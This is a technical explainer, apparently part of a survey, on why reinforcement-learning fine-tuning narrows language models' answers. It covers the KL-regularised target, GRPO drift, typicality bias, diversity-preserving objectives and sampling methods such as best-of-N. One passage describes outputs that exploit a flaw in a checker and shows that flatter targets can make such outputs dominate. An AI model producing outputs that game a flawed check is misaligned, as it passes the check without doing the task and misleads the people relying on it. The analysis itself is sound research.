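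Neither β nor the random seed affects the proportion of 1s and 2s in the target, so if the target caused the collapse, every successful run would end with the same mixture. But one run stayed mixed, and the others did not all settle on the same number. So the collapse comes from training, and it isn't good evidence for the broader claim that maximizing the objective requires losing variety.

The objective is partly responsible, because a weak penalty does little to prevent the collapse. If the reference model gave the two numbers equally often, the penalty for always answering 1 would be only 0.02 points of reward at β = 0.03, the highest value in that range. A slight push toward either number can therefore change the policy a lot.

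### How training drifts away from equal answers

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, looked for the source of such a push in a simulation small enough to follow in detail. Their policy chooses among 300 responses. Two groups of 20 responses each are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other 260 earn 0. The two groups, called modes, represent different ways of solving a problem. Each mode starts with a probability of about 48%, and training uses an objective like GRPO's.

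The two modes would stay equal if every update used exact averages, but real training estimates those averages from a small sample. Suppose a group of eight responses contains five from mode 1, two from mode 2 and one wrong response. GRPO gives each correct response a relative score of about 0.38, so mode 1 receives a total push of 1.9 and mode 2 receives 0.8. Mode 1 gets the larger push only because it came up more often in this sample, and the update makes it a little more likely to come up in the next.

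Chance could favour mode 2 next time, so chance alone would make the imbalance wander back and forth. But Sinha and colleagues showed that the ordinary gradient also tends to favour the more common of two equally good answers. They describe an exact tie as unstable because sampling noise breaks it and the gradient then widens the gap. In the simulation, the imbalance between the two modes grew with groups of 8, 16 and 32 responses, generally faster with the smaller groups.

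Li and colleagues then tested whether a mode that has become rare can recover. They call a mode under-sampled when a group contains fewer than one response from it on average, which for groups of eight means a probability below 12.5%. They ran 900 simulations with different group sizes, two penalty strengths (0.01 and 0.05), and a second mode of 20, 10 or 5 responses. In 832 of the simulations, one of the modes became under-sampled within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of these modes recovered during the next 200 steps, and most fell to nearly zero probability.

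Fine-tuned models give less varied answers because the policy learns only from the responses it samples. A mode with a probability of 0.5% appears in about one in 26 groups of eight samples. In the other groups it receives no reward, however good its responses are.

These results don't follow from the target distributions. Even the smallest mode, with 5 of the 25 correct responses, has a fifth of the probability under π*, so a group of eight responses sampled from π* would contain 1.6 from that mode on average. All 832 cases were therefore departures from the target, even though the runs included a KL penalty. In a language model, an update for one answer also changes the probability of similar answers. The simulation leaves out this important effect, which could speed up the drift or slow it down.

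The drift can continue even after a model has stopped making mistakes. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to find routes through a network of 100 points. The model earned a reward of 1 for writing any sequence of connected points from a given start to a given destination. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the start-destination pairs used in training, but the number of different valid routes among 100 samples kept falling until it gave a single route for each pair. Accuracy on new pairs fell as training continued.

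Wang and colleagues prove that, once invalid steps have disappeared, the expected distance from an even spread over the valid steps never shrinks. At that stage every sampled route earns the full reward, so each update makes the steps just taken more likely. Averaged over all possible samples, the updates to the model's scores cancel out, but they can still reduce variety. If the model starts with an even split between two valid steps, whichever one it takes becomes more likely, and is then sampled and reinforced more often.

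Standard GRPO would stop at this point if every answer were correct, because a group of correct answers gives it no reward signal. But an occasional wrong answer keeps it going, and long training schedules leave plenty of time for wrong answers to appear. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. The model has little accuracy left to gain on such problems, but its solutions can still become more alike.

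### A reward that prefers typical text

Sampling noise and weak penalties can destroy variety even when the reward is fair, and a reward based on people's judgements may be unfair. *Typicality bias* is judges' tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text to equally good but more unusual text. Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a cause of lost variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) follows them in treating the loss as partly a problem with the data, which a better algorithm alone would not remove.

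The effect on the target is easy to work out. Text that sounds typical is roughly text to which the reference model gives a high probability. Suppose, then, that the learned reward equals the true quality r plus a bonus for typicality:

r(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

where α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the target gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^{1+α/β} exp(r(x,y)/β)

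The reference model's distribution is now raised to a power above 1 and renormalised. This sharpens it, shifting probability from rare answers to common ones. In the four-answer example with β = 1, a bias of α = 0.5 has this effect.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Target without bias | Target with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.500 | 0.239 | 0.340 |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.390 | 0.429 |
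| C | 1 | 0.150 | 0.195 | 0.152 |
| D | 2 | 0.050 | 0.177 | 0.079 |

The best answer, D, loses more than half of its probability because it is unusual. B and C are equally good, so without the bias their probabilities in the target have the same two-to-one ratio as in the reference model. The bias raises that ratio to 2.8 to one.

A weak penalty magnifies even a slight bias, because the exponent depends on α/β. Suppose that one of two equally good texts is 22,000 times likelier than the other under the reference model, a modest gap for all but very short texts, and that judges choose the likelier text 73% of the time, which corresponds to α = 0.1. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, and under the target that text is almost 500 million times likelier than the other. Reducing β further increases this imbalance, whereas without the bias it would not change the ratio between equally good texts.

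The objective shows the same effect. It favours typical text through a term for probability under the reference model, and variety through an entropy term. The bias raises the weight on the reference-model term from β to α + β and leaves the weight on entropy at β.

If judges do have this bias, training a model on their preferences should make its answers less varied. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) predicts less variety after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning for OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model from the same family as Olmo 3, on the grounds that DPO's preference data carry the bias. Karouzos and colleagues' Olmo 3 measurements fit this prediction for the Instruct line, where DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety. In the Think line it removed 4%, perhaps because little was left to remove, and variety rose slightly on a few mathematics and programming tasks.

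A drop at that stage is weak evidence for this cause, though. DPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in its loss function as well as its data, and some of the Instruct preferences came from a language model instead of people. A more direct test would take pairs of answers of equal quality, check whether judges prefer the one with the higher probability under the reference model, and estimate α, the slope relating their preference to that probability.

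Zhang and colleagues also devised Verbalized Sampling, which prompts a model to write several answers with their probabilities and then draws from that list. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, this avoids the collapse without further training. If so, fine-tuned models can still produce unusual answers and have only become unlikely to give them first. That would be consistent with a sharpened target distribution, in which rare answers keep some probability, but also with other causes.

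Typicality bias can't explain the collapse in the experiment with 1 and 2 or in the simulation with two modes. In both, an automatic check gives every correct answer the same reward, so α is zero among correct answers.

### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse or cause it?

The literature contains theorems that appear to contradict each other. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues named their paper after the claim that KL-regularised reinforcement learning is designed to produce mode collapse. Both papers start from the same formula for π*.

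Juneja and colleagues mean something different by collapse than GX-Chen and colleagues do. Juneja and colleagues train one model to write plausible but wrong steps of reasoning, so that a second model can learn to detect them, and they want the errors to be varied. They prove that if the reference model gives every output a positive probability, the optimal policy π* does too, because an exponential is never zero. For GX-Chen and colleagues, a distribution has collapsed if some good outputs have a low probability, even if it isn't zero.

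A distribution can keep every answer possible and still produce the same answer in nearly every sample. In the four-answer example, the target at β = 0.2 gives all four answers some probability, but D has 94% and A has 0.04%.

An output can have a positive probability and still be so unlikely that nobody would ever see it, as the settings in Juneja and colleagues' own experiments show. They used a KL penalty of strength 0.01 and an entropy bonus with the same weight. According to a more general formula in the paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, the exponent divides the reward by the sum of the two weights, so a difference of one point in expected reward multiplies the odds between two outputs by e^{50}, or about 5 × 10^21. Juneja and colleagues do note that the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty approaches zero.

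Another claim is that training with a KL penalty preserves more variety than training without one. Wang and colleagues found this in their route-finding experiments. At the end of training, models with a KL penalty still gave many different valid routes, whereas the model without one gave a single route per pair. Models trained with a stronger penalty kept more routes but were less accurate on the training pairs.

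They also work out which policies penalised training can settle on. In such a policy, the probability of each possible next step is either zero or proportional to the base model's probability times an exponential factor, much as in the Boltzmann formula. The zero case doesn't occur for the optimal policy in Juneja and colleagues' proof. It arises here because the policy learns from its own samples. The penalty can slow the loss of a step, but once the step has vanished from those samples, neither the reward nor the penalty can bring it back.

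When a reward only marks answers as correct or incorrect, the target distribution has no conflict between accuracy and variety. If training always reached that target, developers could weaken the KL penalty and gain accuracy without losing any correct solutions. In practice, training drifts from the target, and a penalty strong enough to counter the drift also keeps the policy close to the reference model's mistakes, which limits accuracy.

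How worthwhile this trade-off is depends on the reference model, which Wang and colleagues suggest is why reports on the KL penalty disagree. When the reference model is capable, staying near it preserves useful alternatives and helps on new problems. A weak reference model gives very little probability to some valid steps that training needs to make more common, and the penalty hinders that increase.

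## Which other objectives keep answers varied?

Because a strong KL penalty can limit accuracy, researchers have looked for other ways to keep good answers varied. Some methods change the penalty or the reward, which changes the optimal policy. Others keep the same optimal policy but change how training fits the model to it.

### What replaces the exponential under another penalty

The exponential in the Boltzmann formula comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. To see this, replace the KL penalty with a general f-divergence, which is the average under the reference model of φ(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for some convex function φ. The Lagrange calculation then gives

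φ′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = (r(y) − c)/β

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The usual penalty has φ(u) = u log u, so φ′ is a logarithm plus a constant, and solving for π(y) gives an exponential. For a common family called the α-divergences, Dai and Du give a formula with powers instead:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · [1 + (α − 1)(r(y) − c)/β]^{1/(α−1)}

If the bracket is negative, it is set to zero. As α approaches 1, the penalty becomes the usual KL(policy‖reference). As α approaches 0, it becomes the forward penalty KL(reference‖policy), and the formula becomes β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)).

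Another objective drops the reference model and adds η times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. Its optimum is exp(r(y)/η)/Z. The table compares these optima for the four-answer example, with β = η = 1.

| Objective | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 1) | D (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-divergence, α = 2 | 0.225 | 0.435 | 0.218 | 0.122 |
| KL(policy‖reference), α → 1 | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 |
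| α-divergence, α = 1/2 | 0.240 | 0.337 | 0.169 | 0.254 |
| KL(reference‖policy), α → 0 | 0.234 | 0.264 | 0.132 | 0.370 |
| Entropy bonus only | 0.072 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.534 |

As α falls, the rare answer D gains probability. But B remains twice as likely as C under every f-divergence penalty that uses the reference model, because the two answers are equally good and π(y)/π_ref(y) depends only on the reward.

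The penalties differ most for very rare answers. Suppose a fifth answer, E, has a reward of 3 and a reference probability of one in a million. At β = 1, the usual penalty raises its probability to about one in 100,000. The forward penalty raises it to 56%, because it barely penalizes giving a rare answer too much probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a forward KL penalty does not, in general, minimise a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. In their experiment with 1 and 2, switching to this penalty did not prevent collapse.

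### An entropy bonus without a reference model

Dropping the reference model is risky for language. Suppose that one in 10^300 of the roughly 10^470 texts of 100 tokens is readable and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Readable texts then have half of the optimum's probability only if e^{1/η} = 10^300, which requires η to be about 0.0014. If η is noticeably larger, almost all of the optimum's probability goes to gibberish.

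Training starts from a fluent model and may stop long before it reaches this optimum. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested what happens during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries that score well with a learned reward model, using a KL penalty in some runs and an entropy bonus in others. They divided the bonus by the length of the summary because a model could otherwise increase it by writing longer summaries.

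At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL runs trained stably, but the entropy runs quickly over-optimised, meaning that the learned reward rose while the summaries got worse. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably with the entropy bonus, but the smallest did about as well without it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point with any of six bonus strengths, even at a still lower learning rate.

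Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to how each term responds when the policy drifts. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The entropy bonus gives an answer a larger reward as its probability shrinks, so it pulls the policy towards a uniform distribution over all texts rather than towards fluent ones. When they penalised entropy instead, the smallest model no longer over-optimised at the higher learning rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still did.

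Each setting had only one run, on one task, so the middle-sized model's odd behaviour could be partly chance. A failure at all six strengths is harder to attribute to chance.

The entropy-only optimum has worked better with a fixed set of answers. Solving it for the reward, as DPO does with the Boltzmann formula, gives a loss that needs no reference model. Çağatan and Akgün show that an existing method, Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), uses this loss but also divides log probabilities by answer length and requires a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers. They suggest that the margin and the fixed data partly make up for the lack of a reference model.

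### Separate weights for entropy and closeness

A compromise is to keep the KL penalty and add an entropy bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a penalty strength β and a bonus strength η:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^{β/(β+η)} exp(r(y)/(β+η))

The exponent on the reference model is below 1, so common answers lose some of their advantage. With β = η = 0.5, the four answers have probabilities of 0.144, 0.304, 0.215 and 0.337. B is now only 1.4 times as likely as C.

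Typicality bias has the opposite effect, raising the exponent above 1. If the entropy bonus is as strong as the bias, the exponent returns to 1, which gives the unbiased Boltzmann distribution at a higher temperature, β + η instead of β.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use separate weights in Soft Preference Learning. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) aims for more variety in wording and meaning.

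Flattening the reference distribution also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose that at each position the reference model gives ten sensible tokens a combined 95% chance, shared equally, and spreads the other 5% equally over 49,990 senseless ones. If the reward does not counteract the flattening, an exponent of 0.9 raises the chance of picking a senseless token to 14%, and an exponent of 0.5 raises it to 94%. Each senseless token is still very unlikely, but there are thousands of them. So a small entropy bonus can be useful even where a large one would ruin the text.

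### Making all good outputs equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method that flattens the target only among good outputs. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) uses a threshold τ to decide which outputs are good. Its anchor, z, is the good output that the reference model finds most probable. Each good output y then gets the reward

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

instead of its own, while the others keep theirs. The added term exactly offsets how rare y is, so the Boltzmann formula gives every good output the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β).

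In the four-answer example with τ = 1 and β = 1, B is the anchor. B's reward stays at 1, while C's rises to 1.69 and D's to 2.79. Under the target distribution, B, C and D each have a probability of 0.277, and A has 0.170. D has no advantage over B and C even though its original reward was higher, so the choice of threshold matters a lot.

MARA needs no measure of how different two outputs are, and it adds little computation. In practice, it picks the anchor from the current batch of samples. If the reward's range is unknown, it can set the threshold at an upper percentile of the batch's rewards. The adjustment is small when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.001, an output e^{50} times rarer than the anchor gets only 0.05 added to its reward.

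In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs ended with a nearly even split. GX-Chen and colleagues also included MARA in their chat test with Qwen3-1.7B, where a second reward model, not used in training, scored the answers too.

| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
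| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA scored highest on the second reward model, variety of wording and number of distinct answers, though RLOO earned a slightly higher training reward. The base model had the most variety of meaning, and MARA with the usual KL penalty had the least. MARA with the forward KL penalty gave 0.74 more distinct answers than RLOO, about twice the standard error of the difference. With the usual penalty, MARA's lead over RLOO in distinct answers was within the noise.

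The results on drug molecules are also mixed. On two design tasks, adding MARA to REINVENT, a leading reinforcement-learning method for molecules, produced 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules on average over five runs. The combination also needed fewer reward evaluations to find the first hundred. But the molecules were not clearly more varied in structure, and on one task a count of structurally different groups fell from 67 to 59.

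This gap between unique and different outputs also matters for text. MARA's target gives every good text equal probability, so a solution with a thousand acceptable phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of a solution with only one. Long answers can also benefit, because there are usually more ways to word them.

### Making probability proportional to reward

Sinha and colleagues work with outcomes instead of texts. An outcome is the final result, such as a molecule or a graph, however the model arrives at it. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward of each outcome by its current probability, which removes the advantage that common outcomes have in ordinary training. In their idealised learner, the adjustable score of outcome i then changes at the rate

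r_i − p_i Σ_k r_k

The rate is zero when p_i = r_i/Σ_k r_k, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the four-answer example, this gives D a probability of 0.5, B and C 0.25 each, and A zero. The reference model does not affect this target unless developers add a KL penalty.

Minimising the forward divergence from the reward-proportional target to the policy gives the same rate of change. The method resists collapse because this divergence becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any outcome with a positive reward.

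Adding a constant to every reward changes this target but not the Boltzmann target. In the example, adding 1 to every reward lowers D's probability from 0.5 to 0.375 and raises A's from zero to 0.125. Inverse probability scaling therefore suits verifiable rewards better than learned reward models, whose zero point is arbitrary.

A language model's outcome probabilities are unknown, so the software estimates them from each group of samples. The earlier group of eight had five responses from mode 1, two from mode 2 and one wrong response. If each mode counts as one outcome, the scaled reward is 1.6 for each mode 1 response and 4 for each mode 2 response. The group average is 2, so the update now favours mode 2, whereas standard GRPO gave mode 1 the larger push.

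The method cannot help an outcome that is missing from the group, and it poorly estimates the probability of rare outcomes that do appear. If an outcome with a true probability of 0.5% appears once among eight samples, the method estimates its probability as 12.5%, so it multiplies the reward by 8 instead of 200.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of language-model reasoning tasks with many valid answers. They measured the share of all valid answers that each trained model found.

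| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but they depend on the settings. On the causal task, the share ranged from 18% to 44% as the group size and the limit on the scaling changed. The method also assumes that outcomes are easy to identify and count, which is rarely true of essays or long proofs. In a small grid experiment, the method kept two equally rewarded outcomes about equally common, but the policy still used only a few of the paths leading to each.

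The molecule results are harder to interpret. With a budget of 5,000 reward evaluations on the ALL-AMIDE task, inverse probability scaling found 1,478 molecules above a reward of 0.80, while REINVENT found one. But when GX-Chen and colleagues tested REINVENT on a task of the same name, it needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find its first hundred. The set-ups must differ in some important way, so the advantage of inverse probability scaling may be due more to a weak baseline than to the method itself.

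Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, use a different method to sample outputs in proportion to their reward. They treat probability as a flow that starts at the empty output, divides at each partial output and ends at the complete ones. Training balances the flow into and out of each partial output and matches the flow into each complete output to its reward. Using π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) in place of the reward makes the Boltzmann distribution the target.

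FlowRL, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to language models by learning the partition function along with the policy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL still minimises the reverse divergence, so they expect it to concentrate on a few answers. In their tests, FlowRL did little better than GRPO on optimisation problems and worse on mathematics. It also did worse on two of the three HypoSpace tasks. These comparisons all come from papers that propose rival methods, so they are weak evidence against FlowRL.

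Li, Li and colleagues propose Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which compares answers only within a sampled group. It gives each answer a target share proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the answer's reward and T is a temperature. It then computes the policy's shares from each answer's average log probability per token, and adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to GRPO's loss. This requires only the group's partition function, which is easy to compute.

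Because the objective averages over tokens, a perfect match would make the probability of a whole answer of L tokens proportional to exp(L r/T), not to exp(r/T) as the paper states. With T = 1 and 400 tokens, the effective temperature is 0.0025, so small differences in reward would still produce a very concentrated distribution. A perfect match would, however, make equally good answers of the same length equally likely.

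In tests with models of 7 billion parameters, DMPO improved the average quality of solutions to hard optimisation problems. As a percentage of a strong solver's result, quality was 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. The paper claims that DMPO had the highest rate of valid solutions on the image problems, at 61.9%, but its own results give 62.7% for a version of GRPO trained to maximise pass@k.

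Solutions improved in these tests, but the tests do not directly measure how many different solutions there were. DMPO's entropy during training was lower than GRPO's. Better exploration may explain the gains, but the evidence for more varied final answers is indirect.

### Fitting the filtered model directly

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the filtered model is already the right target for verifiable rewards. They attribute the loss of variety to the reverse KL divergence that ordinary training minimises.

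The reverse divergence from the filtered model is infinite for every standard language model, as it is for π*. Dymetman points out that training therefore cannot minimise it directly. The forward divergence is finite, and minimising it amounts to imitating samples from the filtered model. The simplest way to do that is to train on the base model's correct answers.

Kruszewski and colleagues use α-divergences to move between the two directions. Here the α-divergence measures the distance from the policy to the target, whereas in the earlier formulas it penalized departures from the reference model. If the network could represent the filtered model exactly, every α would have the same optimum. The choice of α matters when the network can only approximate the filtered model or when training stops early.

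In their method, α-DPG, an answer y receives the training signal

(p(y)/π(y))^{1−α} − 1

where p is the filtered model. To compute p(y), the software estimates the pass rate from the sampled answers. A correct answer gets a large signal if the policy gives it much less probability than the target does, and a wrong answer always gets −1.

In the prime-number example, the filtered model answers 11 two-thirds of the time and 13 the other third. Suppose the policy currently answers 11 with probability 0.9 and 13 with probability 0.05.

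| α | Signal for 11 | Signal for 13 | Signal for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward) | −0.26 | 5.67 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.14 | 1.58 | −1 |
| 0.999 (nearly reverse) | −0.0003 | 0.002 | −1 |

A small α strongly favours the neglected answer. With α close to 1, both correct answers get almost the same signal, as in ordinary training on a correct-or-incorrect reward.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. With α = 0.25, the model had the highest pass@256 of all the methods they compared, and its pass@1 was considerably higher than the base model's. With α of at least 0.995, pass@1 matched that of standard reinforcement learning, and pass@256 was usually higher. GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the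 base model, but by 16 attempts the base model solved more problems.

A small α lowers the success rate on the first attempt. The forward direction penalises missing a correct answer heavily but penalises wrong answers less, which is why the best forward fit in Dymetman's example with 27 sequences failed the check so often. Small values of α also make training unstable unless the software caps the signal. Kruszewski and colleagues capped it at 10, but they tested only one model on one kind of task.

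The experiment shows that α controls the trade-off, but it doesn't show that the reverse divergence caused the loss of variety. Most of the standard methods compared used no KL penalty, so they differed from α-DPG in their target as well as in the direction of fit. GRPO with a fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) also kept nearly all problems solvable, although α = 0.25 did better overall. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated α's effect on the path of training from its effect on the best compromise. They suggest raising α gradually during training to separate the two.

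### Rewarding answers for being different

Another approach is to measure variety and reward it. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) did this in a path-finding task with Qwen3-1.7B. Each graph had several valid paths through different categories of objects, such as birds or fruits. A path earned extra reward for every other path in its group that shared none of its categories. Models trained with this bonus explored significantly more categories than models trained with plain GRPO.

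Nicolicioiu and colleagues mainly study self-distillation, which has the opposite effect. In this method, a copy of the model is given a correct answer and then guides the model's own attempts token by token. They derive the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by an exponential factor, as in the Boltzmann formula. But a measure of how much more likely the copy is to produce the answer after being given a correct one replaces the reward in the exponent.

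This measure can favour common answers even when all correct answers are equally good. Suppose that the copy is shown 11 two-thirds of the time and 13 one-third, and that it repeats the answer it was shown with probability 0.9 and gives the other with probability 0.05. Without a further KL penalty, the optimal ratio of 11 to 13 rises from 2 to 2.6. In the path-finding task, self-distillation gave good accuracy on the first attempt but explored the fewest categories. A new objective can therefore have a narrower optimum than the Boltzmann distribution.

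A model can earn a bonus for being different by writing irrelevant or badly written answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* presents MoDA, a method that gives the bonus only to answers above a quality threshold. A separate reward model scores five answers from the original model to set the threshold for each prompt. The policy then writes six answers under six numbered roles, and each answer above the threshold earns a bonus for its distance in meaning from the nearest other answer. Further penalties discourage excessive length and switching to another language.

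After training Qwen3-8B this way, 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue" contained 40 different shades, up from about 18. A measure of variety in meaning reached 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best competing method. That measure closely resembles the bonus used in training, so the count of shades is better evidence. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks also rose by 10.3 percentage points. The method requires more resources than MARA because it needs a reward model, a measure of distance and several answers to every prompt. Since the bonus depends on the other answers in the group, the simple Boltzmann formula no longer describes the optimum.

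### When a flatter target is worse

Every method that reduces the reference model's influence also discards some of what that model has learned. The reference model may rarely give an answer because the answer is unusual, but also because it is confused, unreadable or wrong. Little is lost if the reward penalizes every such fault, but if it misses some, flattening the reference model's distribution can make faulty answers more likely.

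Suppose a checker accepts 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are real solutions and 990 exploit a flaw in the check. Under the reference model, the real solutions have a total probability of 20%, and the faulty ones 0.02%. The filtered model keeps these proportions, so only 0.1% of its outputs are faulty. If the target distribution instead made all accepted outputs equally likely, 99% of outputs would be faulty. MARA with a very weak penalty has this target, and so does inverse probability scaling if each output counts as a separate outcome.

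Real training would probably not get that far, because the policy might never sample most of the faulty outputs. It might also never sample a very rare good solution. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater variety can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward favours them or doesn't penalise them enough. They recommend further safeguards, such as toxicity filters for generated molecules.

A flat target makes most sense when the reference model's preferences are clearly arbitrary and the check is reliable, as when the task is to choose between 1 and 2 at random. For open-ended writing with a learned reward, the reference model's preferences reflect quality as well as habit, and none of these objectives can separate the two.

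## How can one sample the distribution without fine-tuning?

A reference model and a reward already define π*, so software can sample from it, exactly or approximately, by doing extra computation each time it answers a prompt. Dai and Du describe fine-tuning as a way to do this computation in advance. Doing it for each answer instead lets developers change the reward or β without retraining, and avoids the risk that training drifts towards a few answers.

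### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws an answer y from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. It repeats this until it accepts an answer. The accepted answer is an exact sample from π*, like the answers that the judge accepts in the Bayesian interpretation.

The average number of draws is exp(r_max/β)/Z(x). In the four-answer example this is 3.5 at β = 1 and 19 at β = 0.2. It never exceeds 20, however small β is, because the best answer, D, makes up one in 20 of the reference model's answers.

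With a verifiable reward, the average number of draws simplifies to μ/a, the target's pass rate divided by the base model's. Reaching a 90% pass rate takes 9 draws on average if the base model passes 10% of the time, and 900 if it passes 0.1% of the time. As β goes to zero, the software accepts only correct answers, and the average rises to 1/a, which is 10 draws for the first base model and 1,000 for the second.

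The average number of draws also equals the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all answers. The logarithm of that largest ratio is at least as large as the average log ratio under π*, which is the KL divergence. Rejection sampling therefore takes at least e^KL draws on average. That is at least 7 draws for a KL divergence of 2 nats, and at least 22,000 for 10 nats.

Rejection sampling uses the fewest draws on average of any method that samples π* exactly by returning one of the complete answers it draws from the reference model. At β = 0.2, the target requires returning D 94% of the time, so a method must draw D in at least 94% of its runs. D appears in 5% of draws, so the method needs at least 0.942/0.05 ≈ 19 draws on average, which is the number rejection sampling uses.

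The practical difficulty is choosing r_max. A correct-or-incorrect check has a known maximum of 1, but a learned reward model usually has no known maximum. If developers set r_max one point too high, the samples are still exact, but at β = 0.1 each accepted answer takes about 22,000 times as many attempts on average. If they set it too low, the software always accepts answers that score above it, so the best answers come up less often than they should.

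### Importance resampling

Importance resampling uses a fixed number of samples and does not require r_max. It draws N answers from the reference model, gives each a weight of exp(r/β), and returns one with probability proportional to its weight. With N = 1 the result is a sample from the reference model. As N grows, the distribution of the result approaches π*, though it is exact only in the limit.

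A small batch often doesn't include a rare, good answer. Rejection sampling needs 19 draws on average at β = 0.2. With that many draws, D appears in only 62% of batches, so importance resampling returns it at most 62% of the time instead of 94%. With 100 draws, D appears in 99.4% of batches.

A related method picks a varied set of answers from a weighted pool of N answers. According to *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), the KL divergence between the method's output and its target falls in proportion to 1/N.

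The draws can also come from a fine-tuned policy π_θ. Each answer then gets the weight

π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / π_θ(y|x)

If the policy already equals π*, every weight equals Z(x) and one draw is enough. If it is close to π*, reweighting a modest batch corrects most of the remaining error. But reweighting can't restore an answer that the policy never gives, such as 13 when the policy always answers 11 to the prime-number prompt.

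Rejection sampling and importance resampling require only the text of the answers and their rewards when the answers are drawn from the reference model. Both methods therefore work even if the model is available only through an interface that returns only text.

### Best-of-N is a Boltzmann distribution

The most common method that avoids fine-tuning is best-of-N, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Its output follows a Boltzmann distribution, but with a different reward from the one used to pick the answer.

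Let F(r) be the share of the reference model's answers whose reward is at most r. This is the quantile of the reward, so F is 0.99 for an answer that beats 99% of the others. Suppose that no two answers tie. Best-of-N returns y if one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all score lower, which gives

π_BoN(y|x) = N π_ref(y|x) F(r(x,y))^{N−1}

Since F^{N−1} = exp((N − 1) log F), this is the Boltzmann formula with log F as the reward, Z = 1/N, and a temperature β = 1/(N − 1) that falls as one draws more answers.

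The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of log(N F^{N−1}) over the answers that best-of-N returns. The average of log F over these answers is −1/N, so

KL(π_BoN‖π_ref) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Each doubling of a large N adds about 0.69 nats. If answers can tie, the divergence is lower than the formula gives.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards, so stretching or squeezing the reward scale has no effect. It can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of N, whereas π* can give nearly all the probability to an answer whose reward is far above all others.

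In the four-answer example, best-of-4 with random tie-breaking gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.063, 0.501, 0.251 and 0.185. The mean reward is 1.12 and the divergence is 0.50 nats. A Boltzmann distribution based on the original reward reaches the same mean reward with a divergence of 0.43 nats, so best-of-N is slightly less efficient than π* by this measure. But best-of-N is simple and always takes exactly N draws.

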